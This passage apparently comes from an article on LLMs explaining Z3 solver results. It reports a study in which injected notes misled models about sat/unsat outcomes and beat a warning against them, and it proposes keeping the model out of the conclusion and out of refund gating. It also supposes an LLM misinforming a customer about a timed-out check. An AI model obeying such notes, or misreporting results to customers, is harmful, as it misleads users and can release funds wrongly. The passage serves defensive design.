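Telling the models to distrust the formula and the notes reduced the rate to 14%. When Huang and Deng wrote new notes to defeat that warning, one succeeded in 43% of trials and another in 22%. Larger models may resist such notes better, but the study did not include any.

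Huang and Deng's remedy is to keep the LLM out of the conclusion. A program translates unsat or sat into the corresponding answer and shows it directly to the user, so no note can reverse it. This separation matters even more for a gate. If the orchestrating program reads Z3's output itself, a misleading note can make the explanation wrong but cannot cause a refund to be released. If an LLM reads the output and decides whether the call may run, the note can also lead it to release the refund.

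Huang and Deng included only formulas that Z3 had decided, so their experiment does not show how models report a timeout. A program can report one with a third fixed message, such as "The refund has not been made because the check did not finish." An LLM left to explain the delay might tell the customer that the refund breaks the shop's policy, which nobody has established, or that the money is on its way.
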